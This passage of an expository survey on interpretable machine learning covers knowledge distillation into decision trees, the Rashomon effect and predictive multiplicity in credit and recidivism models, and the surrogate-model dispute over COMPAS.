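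The trees had too many leaves to read, so Ringer and Tokic pruned them. They removed the branches that the policy used least and kept each cut only if the reward stayed above a set limit. On LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 32 leaves averaged a reward of 206, or 78% of the teacher's. An intermediate version with 126 leaves averaged only 164, so the scores are noisy. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole, pruning reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering the reward.

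A six-leaf tree is certainly readable, but it is less clear that a 32-leaf tree is, because the largest tree in Piltaver and colleagues' study of comprehension had 11 leaves. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, which they say only user studies could confirm. Their pruning also tends to remove rules for rare situations, which an overseer may particularly want to see.

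Older results from Kohler and colleagues are more favourable to trees. Their method, INTERPRETER, lets a tree compare two features at one node, such as a player's current and previous position. Trees with as few as 16 nodes outperformed their teachers on simple control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teachers on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the teacher on HalfCheetah, which suggests that Ringer and Tokic's much larger tree had problems other than its number of leaves. They failed on Walker2d and Hopper, a one-legged robot.

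Two design choices suited these trees to the task. The trees received the coordinates of the objects on the screen, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image. The two-feature questions were also essential, since ordinary trees performed far worse than the teachers on the Atari games.

The training procedure also helped. In a control task, one different action changes every later situation, so a tree that copies its teacher almost perfectly can still drift into situations the teacher never encountered. INTERPRETER therefore runs the tree, records what the teacher would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on those actions. It repeats this until it has ten trees, then keeps the one that earns the most reward. The final tree therefore depends on the true reward as well as the teacher's choices. Because it is the best of ten, its score is partly luck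 unless new test runs confirm it.

### Where students fell short

A student can do much worse than its teacher when its form does not suit the data, as with images. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) reports a teacher that identified 99.25% of handwritten digits correctly. The best distilled tree of up to ten levels identified 86.55%, so it must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 12.7% of the images. The tree tests one pixel at a time, but a digit can shift a few pixels sideways and still be the same digit. Removing the limit on depth raised the tree's accuracy only to 88.28%.

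On Connect-4, where the task is to predict a game's outcome from a board position, the best such tree reached 73.42% accuracy and the teacher 86.62%. Liu and colleagues stopped at ten levels because they considered deeper trees extremely hard to understand. Even a ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves, so their best students were probably unreadable as well as inaccurate.

Trees are better suited to banking data. In the card-fraud test by Biehler and colleagues, the best distilled tree nearly matched the network. The data contained just over a million transactions, of which 0.07% were fraudulent. If fraud was spread evenly over the five months, the single month used for testing held about 150 fraud cases, too few to rank two models with such similar scores.

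The advantage of distillation in that test depended heavily on the size of the tree:

| Depth of tree | Ordinary tree | Ordinary tree, extra fraud cases | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.404 |
| 7 | 0.260 | 0.337 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.263 | 0.408 |

The middle column shows trees trained on data in which the researchers had raised the share of fraud to 0.2% by adding cases. The ordinary trees overfitted and got worse as they grew, but the distilled trees did not. Only the tree of depth 4, which has at most 16 leaves, is small enough of the three for a person to read comfortably. At that depth, a simple correction for the rarity of fraud achieved nearly as much as distillation.

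Biehler and colleagues' second banking task, estimating how much the bank loses on a defaulted account, had mixed results. With a tree of depth 7, distillation raised the share of estimates within five percentage points of the true loss from 28% to 35%, but it also raised the share that missed by more than 20 points from 6% to 11%. The mean squared error stayed about the same. Whether the distilled tree is better depends on whether the bank cares more about typical errors or large ones.

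Distillation can make a student worse. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which small networks learned to classify photographs from a larger network that was right 84.5% of the time. All four sizes tested were less accurate when trained on the teacher's soft targets than when trained on the true labels. The smallest reached 65.84% with the soft targets and 73.15% with the true labels.

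#### Is the best teacher the most accurate one?

The most accurate teacher does not always help a student most. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested five teachers on handwritten digits, ranging from about 25,000 to about 1.2 million parameters. They used each teacher's confidence to decide how much weight the student should give to each training image. The largest teacher was the most accurate, but it reduced the student's error by only about 2%, while one with about 50,000 parameters reduced it by about 5%.

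The largest teacher's confidence scores were close to the maximum for roughly 98% of the images, so they hardly distinguished easy images from hard ones. The smaller teacher's scores varied more, which gave the student more to learn from. Biehler and colleagues similarly conclude, from their own tests and the earlier literature, that results depend on how well the teacher, the student and the data fit together.

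By contrast, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, distilled four tabular foundation models, which are large networks that predict a case in a new table by taking in the table's training rows along with that case. Across 153 datasets, the most accurate teacher produced the best students built from decision trees, and the weakest teacher produced the worst. The exception was that, among students that were small neural networks, the second-best teacher's student had a slightly higher average AUC than the best teacher's (0.846 against 0.842).

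The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A tabular foundation model takes the training rows as input, so if researchers use it to label one of those rows, it repeats the known answer with near-total certainty. Tanna and colleagues avoided this by dividing the data into five parts and having the teacher label each part using only the other four, so their teachers gave informative probabilities. A strong teacher seems to be a problem mainly when it is nearly certain about everything, as on handwritten digits. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so even an excellent network should remain unsure about many applicants.

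### Newer results on tables of data

Loan files are tables, so these newer studies of tabular data are closer to the lender's situation than the lunar lander studies are. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, the best single teacher had an average AUC of 0.908, and its best students averaged 0.882. A student still beat its teacher on two small datasets, cmc (0.774 against 0.766) and kc2 (0.768 against 0.763). On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the student scored 0.950, below both its teacher (0.972) and an ordinary model trained without a teacher (0.978).

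Tanna and colleagues attribute the two wins partly to averaging. Five slightly different versions of the teacher labelled the five parts of the data, and the student smoothed out their individual errors. This is plausible, but they ran each configuration only once, and leads of 0.008 and 0.005 on small datasets could easily be luck.

In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, the same team (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) found that some students matched or exceeded their teachers' AUC across 16 health datasets with two possible outcomes. The team attributes this to soft targets discouraging overfitting. The best of the distilled students whose scores they highlight averaged an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.857 for a plain logistic regression trained without a teacher. A hospital might well accept the logistic regression's slightly lower AUC to have a model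 whose weights its staff can read.

Nobody can read the students in either study, because the successful ones combine up to 300 trees of up to six levels each. The wins therefore show that a model that needs less computation can beat its teacher, which is useful for a bank that needs answers in two milliseconds, but they do not show that a readable model can.

In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), the student, a compact neural network, was slightly less accurate than its teacher on lending data. It was right on 84.50% of cases in a loan-approval dataset, against 84.95% for the teacher, and on 73.0% in a second credit dataset, against 76.5%. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) reports that a separate linear model for each case usually comes close to the teacher's performance, though an overseer then has many small models to read instead of one.

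### Why some students win

At least four things can put a student ahead of its teacher, and several of them can operate at once.

A student may outperform its teacher because its form suits the problem. The dark-matter formula and the Lorenz equations are the best examples, because their advantage appeared on inputs unlike the training data, where having the right form matters most.

The student may overfit less, because a small tree cannot memorise individual borrowers and soft targets reduce the influence of unlucky cases. Born-again networks, introduced in 2018, learn from a teacher with the same architecture. Tanna and colleagues cite them as early evidence that a student can match or exceed its teacher.

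The teacher's outputs may contain information that the student could not get from the labels, and they can supply more training data. Biehler and colleagues tested the effect of adding such data on a dataset of computing times, for which they kept only 3,866 labelled training cases. When they added 11,838 cases labelled by the teacher, the error of a tree of depth 7 fell by more than half. A tree of depth 4 did not improve, presumably because it was too small to use the extra detail. Information from the teacher can explain why a student improves, but to outperform that teacher, the student must also have something the teacher lacks, such as a better form or the true labels.

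Finally, the teacher may simply be bad, as the one on LunarLander was.

#### The label-only control

The most useful way to tell these causes apart is to train the same student again on the true labels alone, with no teacher. If $L$ is this label-only student, then the lead of the distilled student $S$ over its teacher $T$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{acc}(S) - \text{acc}(T) = \underbrace{[\text{acc}(S) - \text{acc}(L)]}_{\text{gain from the teacher}} + \underbrace{[\text{acc}(L) - \text{acc}(T)]}_{\text{student's form alone}} .$$

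If the student's type of model beats the teacher even when trained without the teacher's outputs, either its form suits the problem or the teacher is overfitted or badly trained. If that type of model does worse than the teacher without those outputs but the student still wins, the student needed them to get ahead.

*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) compares a distilled decision tree with a control, an ordinary decision tree, in predicting Boston house prices from 506 observations. The ordinary tree had a mean squared error of 24.9, the distilled tree had 14.9, and the teacher, a random forest that averages many trees, had 10.9. Distillation therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the ordinary tree and the forest. In 100 simulations with a known true function, distillation reduced the median error from 20.32 to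 12.14.

Even this comparison is flawed, because the score of 14.9 is for the whole tree, including parts that nobody is expected to read. Lu and Lee build the tree with a few carefully chosen splits at the top for people to read and large subtrees underneath to improve the predictions.

The table below lists that result with others that include a label-only student. The wafer result comes from a semiconductor plant where Dhurandhar and colleagues predicted how much metal an etching process would remove, for an engineer who preferred decision trees.

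| Task and type of student | Labels alone | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, tree of depth 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 99.25% |
| Connect-4, tree of depth 10 | 70.44% | 73.42% | 86.62% |
| Etched wafers, tree | 74.3% | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| Card fraud, tree of depth 4 (combined score) | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.412 |
| Boston house prices, tree (error, so lower is better) | 24.9 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
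| 153 tabular datasets, 300 trees (AUC) | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Photographs, small network | 73.15% | 65.84% | 84.5% |

The teacher stayed ahead in every row, though distillation helped the student in all but the last. On digits, for example, the teacher's outputs added about two points to a tree that started almost 15 points behind.

The best-known cases are harder to explain because they lack an equally clean comparison. For dark matter, the nearest equivalent is the hand-designed formula, which did worse than the extracted one. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression failed to find the forces between particles when they applied it directly to the raw data, which supports the view that symbolic students need a network to guide the search. Control tasks have no labels, so the equivalent would be a tree of the same size as the student, trained directly on reward.

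The results on cmc, a small dataset, come closest to showing a student beating its teacher in a controlled comparison. An ordinary boosted-tree model scored 0.721, the teacher 0.766 and the student 0.774. If the result is real, the student needed the teacher's information and then improved on it. But the ordinary model was of a slightly different type from the student, so it is not an exact control.

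A fair control needs the same size limit, inputs and amount of tuning as the distilled student. The card-fraud result shows how much the tuning can matter. Distillation appears to add 0.103 to the score when the student is compared with the ordinary tree of depth 4, but it adds only 0.006 when the comparison is with the tree trained on rebalanced data.

Researchers cannot tell from the control whether a student beat its teacher because of the student's form or because the teacher was weak. To find out, they have to train a better teacher and check whether the student still has a lead. The LunarLander results suggest that this student's lead would have disappeared.

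The lender's distilled tree is right 74% of the time and its network 72%. The lender can run the control in an afternoon by training a seven-leaf tree on repayment records alone. If the new tree also reaches 74%, the lender can use it without the network. The new tree may still pick up errors from the records, but it cannot have copied any from the network. If the new tree reaches only 71%, the network's outputs added three points to the distilled tree's accuracy, and the staff should find out what else the distilled tree learned from them.

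## Many equally good models: the Rashomon effect

If the lender trains a second seven-leaf tree on repayment records alone, the new tree may match the first one's 74% accuracy while using different facts about the applicants. Many models often fit the same data about equally well but lead to different conclusions about which facts matter. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

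Breiman's simplest example is a regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew a decision tree, the new one could look quite different and still have almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

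### What counts as equally good

Researchers now call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\} .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models, $\hat L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the data, $\hat f$ is the model in the class with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If the loss is the error rate and $\theta = 0.01$, a model belongs to the set when its accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

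Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set therefore depends on the model class, the data and the tolerance. Suppose the lender's tree is the best model in a class that includes both trees and networks. The network scores two points lower, so it is outside the set if the tolerance is one point and inside if it is three. If the class contains only seven-leaf trees, the network cannot belong. New data could also change whether it belongs, because the size of the tree's lead is uncertain.

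Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment. By that standard, one point is too strict for a lender with only 1,000 test cases. Some researchers measure the tolerance from a reference model instead of the best one, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026). An auditor could use the deployed model as the reference.

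### Seven models of one credit dataset

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO supplied a dataset for a competition in explaining black-box models. The task is to predict from 23 features of a person's credit history whether that person will default on a loan. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how seven types of model performed across ten test samples:

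| Model | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | ±0.017 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.720 | ±0.029 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 0.722 | ±0.022 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | ±0.024 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | ±0.023 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | ±0.023 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | ±0.020 |

The additive risk model is interpretable. It calculates a small risk score for each category of features, such as past delinquencies, then combines those scores in another small model. It came first, but its leads of 0.7 points over logistic regression and 1.6 points over the neural network are smaller than its own spread of 2.0 points. The table therefore supports saying that the additive model is about as good as the others, but not that it is better. A case-by-case comparison, like the one the lender made with McNemar's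 test, might distinguish the models more clearly.

If 0.738 is the best accuracy available, the Rashomon set at a tolerance of one point contains only the additive model and logistic regression. At two points, it contains six of the seven models. It includes the random forest only at 4.1 points, so Rudin and colleagues need a generous tolerance when they place all seven in one set.

Even smaller models do well on this dataset. Rudin and colleagues show a decision tree with seven leaves, the same size as the lender's, that is right about 72% of the time and took a computer 8.1 seconds to find. They also show an additive model that uses 11 features and is right 72.3% of the time. It gives each feature its own points and adds them up, while the tree works entirely through combinations of features.

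Credit scorers noticed decades ago that many different models can perform equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes the experience of Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO). His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on the test sample. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

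#### The same score from different variables

To see which features the FICO models rely on, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time, giving each person someone else's value, and measured how much the loss grew. A score of 1.18 means the loss rose by 18%, and 1.00 means scrambling made no difference.

| Model | External risk score | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
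|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Of these three features, the boosted trees rely most on the external risk score, logistic regression on the use of revolving credit, and the additive model on recent inquiries. The use of revolving credit makes no measurable difference to the additive model, even though the additive model and logistic regression differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point.

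Scrambling can understate a model's reliance on features that overlap. A person who uses most of their available credit probably also has a poor external risk score, so a model that uses both may lose little when either one is scrambled. The additive model's low values may mean that it spreads its reliance over many features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) tested two other popular ways of measuring a feature's influence on simulated data with known relationships. Models with nearly identical accuracy could produce markedly different explanations, and correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations misleading.

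### Why a large Rashomon set often contains a simple model

Rudin and colleagues argue that when there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give a mathematical version of this argument, which compares a complex class of models, such as large decision trees, with a simpler class inside it, such as small trees.

Two models are close if their outputs differ little across the possible inputs. The closeness assumption is that every large tree in the Rashomon set has a small tree within some distance $\delta$ of it. A ball of radius $\delta$ around a large tree in the set contains every model within that distance, so by assumption it contains a small tree. If four of these balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least four different small trees. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

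A second assumption links distance to performance. The loss must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance, then a small tree $f_1$ within $\delta$ of a large tree $f_2$ satisfies

$$\hat L(f_1)\le \hat L(f_2)+K\delta .$$

With $K=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the small tree's loss is at most 0.01 higher. Squared error on a bounded scale is smooth in this sense, but the error rate of yes-or-no decisions is not, because moving a score from 0.501 to 0.499 can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

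This result depends largely on the closeness assumption, which also applies to the best large tree. So if $K\delta$ is below the tolerance, at least one small tree qualifies even when the Rashomon set is tiny, and the size of the set affects only how many small trees qualify.

The size of the Rashomon set matters more when only some complex models have simple neighbours. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the models in a very large complex class are good, a sample of 500 simple models has a 99% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the chance falls to 39%.

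Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an easier check. If several standard methods score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The FICO data fit this description.

### How noisy outcomes help simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer an explanation of why so many models are good. Outcomes such as loan repayment are noisy because they depend partly on events that no application form records, like an accident or a new job.

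A simple calculation shows what noise does to a comparison of models. Suppose that random events flip each outcome with probability $\rho$. A model that would otherwise have had an error rate of $e$ now has an expected error rate of

$$e' = e+\rho(1-2e) .$$

With a noise rate of $\rho=0.2$, error rates of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so both models now fall within a tolerance of three points. In general, noise multiplies the gap by $1-2\rho$.

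Semenova and colleagues base their own argument on variance. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. In the example, the variance of the better model's errors, $e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Performance on the training data then predicts performance on new cases less reliably, and complex models overfit more easily. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.

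Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Allowing decision trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this pattern for decision trees under certain assumptions and found it in trees and linear models across 19 datasets. When good models make up a large share of a class, the packing argument suggests that an even simpler good model may exist.

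The researchers say the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good small decision trees rose on average.

A simple model can do as well as a complex one even if repayment itself doesn't follow simple rules, because noise can make a complex pattern too hard to learn from the available records. The sampling error in the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a lender that collects 100 times as many loan records may find that a complex model then does better.

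### Where simple models fall behind

Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, and compared single decision trees with random forests. On diabetes records, the single tree's error rate was 25.3% and the forest's was 24.2%. On a letter-recognition task, the rates were 12.4% and 3.4%.

Rudin objects that Breiman judged all decision trees by a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best overall tree. Rudin also separates noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Neural networks dominate vision and language, where there is little noise, but have no comparable advantage on many noisy problems.

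Breiman's results partly fit this division, since the forest was only slightly better than the tree on diabetes but much better on letters. But on 214 glass samples, the tree's error rate was 30.4% and the forest's was 22.0%, a large gap on a task that neither model did well. The small sample or the old algorithm may explain the gap.

Handwritten digits are a harder case for the packing argument. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method does well on a standard set of digit images, because the digits look very different. The Rashomon set is therefore large even though there is little noise. Yet the best ten-level tree that Liu and colleagues distilled was almost 13 points less accurate than its teacher. A small tree that tests one pixel at a time is not close to any of the good models, so the closeness assumption fails.

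Large neural networks also have many equally good versions. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a study of image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language models and clinical risk predictors. The researchers trained several copies of each, which usually differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical scores on the ordinary test, but their performance on stress tests, such as pixelated images, varied far more, sometimes ten times as much. The results give no evidence that a readable model could match these networks.

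Rudin and colleagues exempt some tasks from their case for interpretable models. These include tasks on which a black box is 100% accurate (their example is detecting lesions in medical images) and tasks for which nobody needs a reason, such as outlining organs in a scan. They also allow for cases in which nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model. Most of their supporting evidence comes from noisy tabular data, which is also what the lender has.

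### How often good models disagree about a person

An applicant cares less about how many good models exist than about whether another one would have approved the loan. Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about individual cases among models of nearly equal accuracy. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways, both relative to a baseline model $h_0$, such as the one in use. If $S$ is the set of competing models and there are $n$ cases, then

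$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)] .$$

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would change the prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender switched to a single competing model. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different models may change the predictions for different people.

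Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four linear models tie for best, each right 75% of the time and wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about the two groups that one or the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. Every group has a model that gets it wrong, so ambiguity is 100%.

On data about the COMPAS risk score, one linear model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% margin contradicted the best model's prediction. A court that refused to use contradicted predictions would have to set aside the predictions for all of these people. This share is called ambiguity, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) interprets it as the rate at which a cautious system would abstain.

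#### A recidivism study from Catalonia

A more recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found less disagreement. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features each. They trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, to predict whether a person would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They tested the systems on 1,881 people released in 2019.

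The scoring systems performed about as well as CatBoost, a complex model that combines many trees. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people who reoffended and for people who did not, was 70.0% for the scoring systems, 70.7% for CatBoost and 55.3% for RisCanvi.

Singh and Castillo then collected 78 scoring systems within a tolerance of 0.01. Two systems drawn at random agreed, on average, on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Ambiguity within this pool was therefore about 30%, whichever of the 78 is the baseline. Most disagreements were about people who scored near the cut-off. Yet the points the systems gave to individual features varied widely.

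The 30% is not directly comparable with the 44% for COMPAS. Marx and colleagues searched all linear models within the tolerance, while Singh and Castillo had a pool of 78. A larger pool could have raised their figure but not lowered it. Singh and Castillo's systems also had to treat demographic groups similarly and could never lower a person's risk score because of an adverse factor. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement by excluding some models.

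They propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems assigns. Compared with a single scoring system, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%. But it raised the share of reoffenders wrongly labelled as unlikely to reoffend from 17.0% to 31.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two errors.

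#### How much choice the set offers

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that finding every good model is feasible only for certain types of model, so researchers usually train many models with different samples, settings and random seeds and keep the accurate ones. This method can miss good models that would have changed someone's outcome.

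There can also be many good models without much disagreement among them. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks, but those networks disagreed more. Changing the order of the training data tended to produce more near-best networks, which disagreed less.

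Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, question whether the Rashomon set offers as much choice as its advocates hope. Suppose ten people compete for five places and six of them are qualified. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, all equally good by the number of qualified people chosen, but two good models will produce at most two of these selections. All good models may also rate the same qualified person as risky, because they learn from the same incomplete records. If the lender's files omit rent payments, for example, switching to another accurate model may not help a reliable tenant with no other credit history.

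### What a good student shows about the original

If the lender's tree keeps its performance on new data, the staff will know that seven leaves are enough to predict repayment about as well as the network does, at least for similar applicants. They still won't know whether the network works the same way as the tree, since it could reach similar accuracy in many other ways. On the FICO data, a reader who used the additive model to understand the boosted trees would conclude that recent credit inquiries matter more to the trees' predictions than the external risk score, when in fact they matter less.

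The 88% fidelity of the lender's tree is weak evidence that it shares the network's reasoning, even though it learned partly from the network. In Catalonia, pairs of scoring systems agreed on 91% of people on average, though neither had been trained to imitate the other and their points differed widely. However, those systems shared a form and constraints, which would have increased their agreement.

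Imitating the network is also a different task from predicting repayment, and it has its own Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model's outputs contain no noise, because the same applicant always gets the same score. If the network computes something complicated, few simple models will reproduce it closely, even if many predict repayment well. A tree with seven leaves may therefore be enough to replace the network, while a tree that imitates it faithfully may be too large to read.

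## What an audit of one good model says about another

Suppose the lender keeps using its network to decide loans and hires an auditor, who examines the seven-leaf tree because it is readable. The auditor finds that the tree predicts repayment well, uses only permitted facts and makes errors at similar rates across groups. The lender then argues that the network must be sound too, since the tree learned from it and the two are about equally accurate.

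That conclusion does not follow, because accuracy is the only one of these properties that the lender has measured in both models. Whether the auditor's other findings apply to the network depends on whether they concern the loan records or the tree.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about the records hold whichever model the lender runs. If one branch misreported its defaults, for example, both the tree and the network learned from the false entries. The tree's accuracy also shows that the recorded facts are enough to predict repayment correctly for about 74% of similar applicants, though a better model might reach 80% with the same facts.

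An audit of the tree can also suggest what to test in the network. If a hospital found the misleading asthma pattern from Lipton's example in a readable model, it would have good reason to suspect that a network trained on the same records had learned the pattern too. It could check by changing only the asthma entry in some patients' files and seeing whether the network's output changed.

The auditor's findings about which facts the tree uses, whom it refuses and how it handles an odd application are evidence about the tree alone. The FICO, Catalan and image-classifier studies found that equally accurate models can rely on different features, contradict one another about individuals and handle unusual inputs differently.

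As with overall accuracy, the two models' error rates in a group can differ by no more than the share of that group on which they disagree. In the earlier example, the tree and the network disagreed on 26 of the 100 self-employed applicants. If the tree is wrong on 30% of them, the network's error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 56%, so the audit of the tree is nearly useless for judging the network on this group. If the models disagreed on only 2% of the group, the range would be 28% to 32%. The overall disagreement rate of 12% can't replace the group's own rate in this calculation, because one small group could account for most of the disagreements.

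### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The best-known attempt to judge an opaque model through a readable one concerns COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) reports that judges in several American states, including New York, Wisconsin and Florida, receive COMPAS predictions. The maker of COMPAS, Northpointe, now trades as equivant and has kept the formula secret.

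ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) used scores from Broward County, Florida, obtained through a public-records request. It focused on people scored before trial and matched them with later criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or above as higher risk.

It then analyzed the scores in two quite different ways. First, it compared them directly with whether people reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

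The other was to fit a logistic regression that predicted whether a defendant would get a higher-risk score. Its main terms, for 6,172 defendants, were

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,[\text{Black}] + 1.308\,[\text{age}<25] - 1.356\,[\text{age}>45] + 0.269\,(\text{priors}) + \dots$$

where $p$ is the probability of a higher-risk score and each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining terms covered sex, other racial categories, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after controlling for these factors. For the score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

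The 45% applies to the regression's baseline defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. His probability of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. If he had ten prior offences, the same coefficient would give probabilities of 76% if he is white and 84% if he is Black, a relative increase of only a tenth.

This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, while the error rates come from COMPAS's actual scores. A flaw in one analysis therefore doesn't invalidate the other.

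### The reply about age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that the regression misrepresented how COMPAS uses age. They started from a formula in the company's guide for practitioners. To calculate the violent-crime score, it adds up age, age at first arrest and several measures of past behaviour, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Only the two age variables can lower the score. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest scores for their age, and if the formula is right, those scores should decline in a straight line as age rises.

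The violent-crime score fell along a curve, dropping more slowly at older ages. The researchers fitted a line with three bends to data from 92 such people. The score fell by 0.205 points per year of age until about 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that.

ProPublica's regression gave everyone under 25 the same age term. On the fitted curve, age lowers the violent-crime score by 0.92 points between 18 and 24, almost as much as the 1.09 points between 25 and 45. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants. A regression that ignores age differences among people under 25 can therefore attribute part of the effect of age to race.

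(Rudin and her co-authors had made a mistake of their own about the regression. A preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), described it as linear in age, which the published article corrected to three broad age groups. Anyone could check that, because ProPublica had released its data and code.)

Their second argument was that a surrogate can do nearly as well without race. They subtracted the fitted age curve from the general COMPAS score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. These were the typical errors, measured as root mean squared error:

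| Type of surrogate | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Adding race reduced the error by only 2–3%. Rudin and colleagues had also reproduced ProPublica's large race coefficient, but they pointed out that an accurate surrogate that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after controlling for age and criminal history.

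But the surrogates without race don't prove that hypothesis either. Adding race slightly improved all four types of model. The researchers also lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, which they believed to be highly correlated with race. In the surrogates, race may be standing in for some of those answers.

### What remains contested

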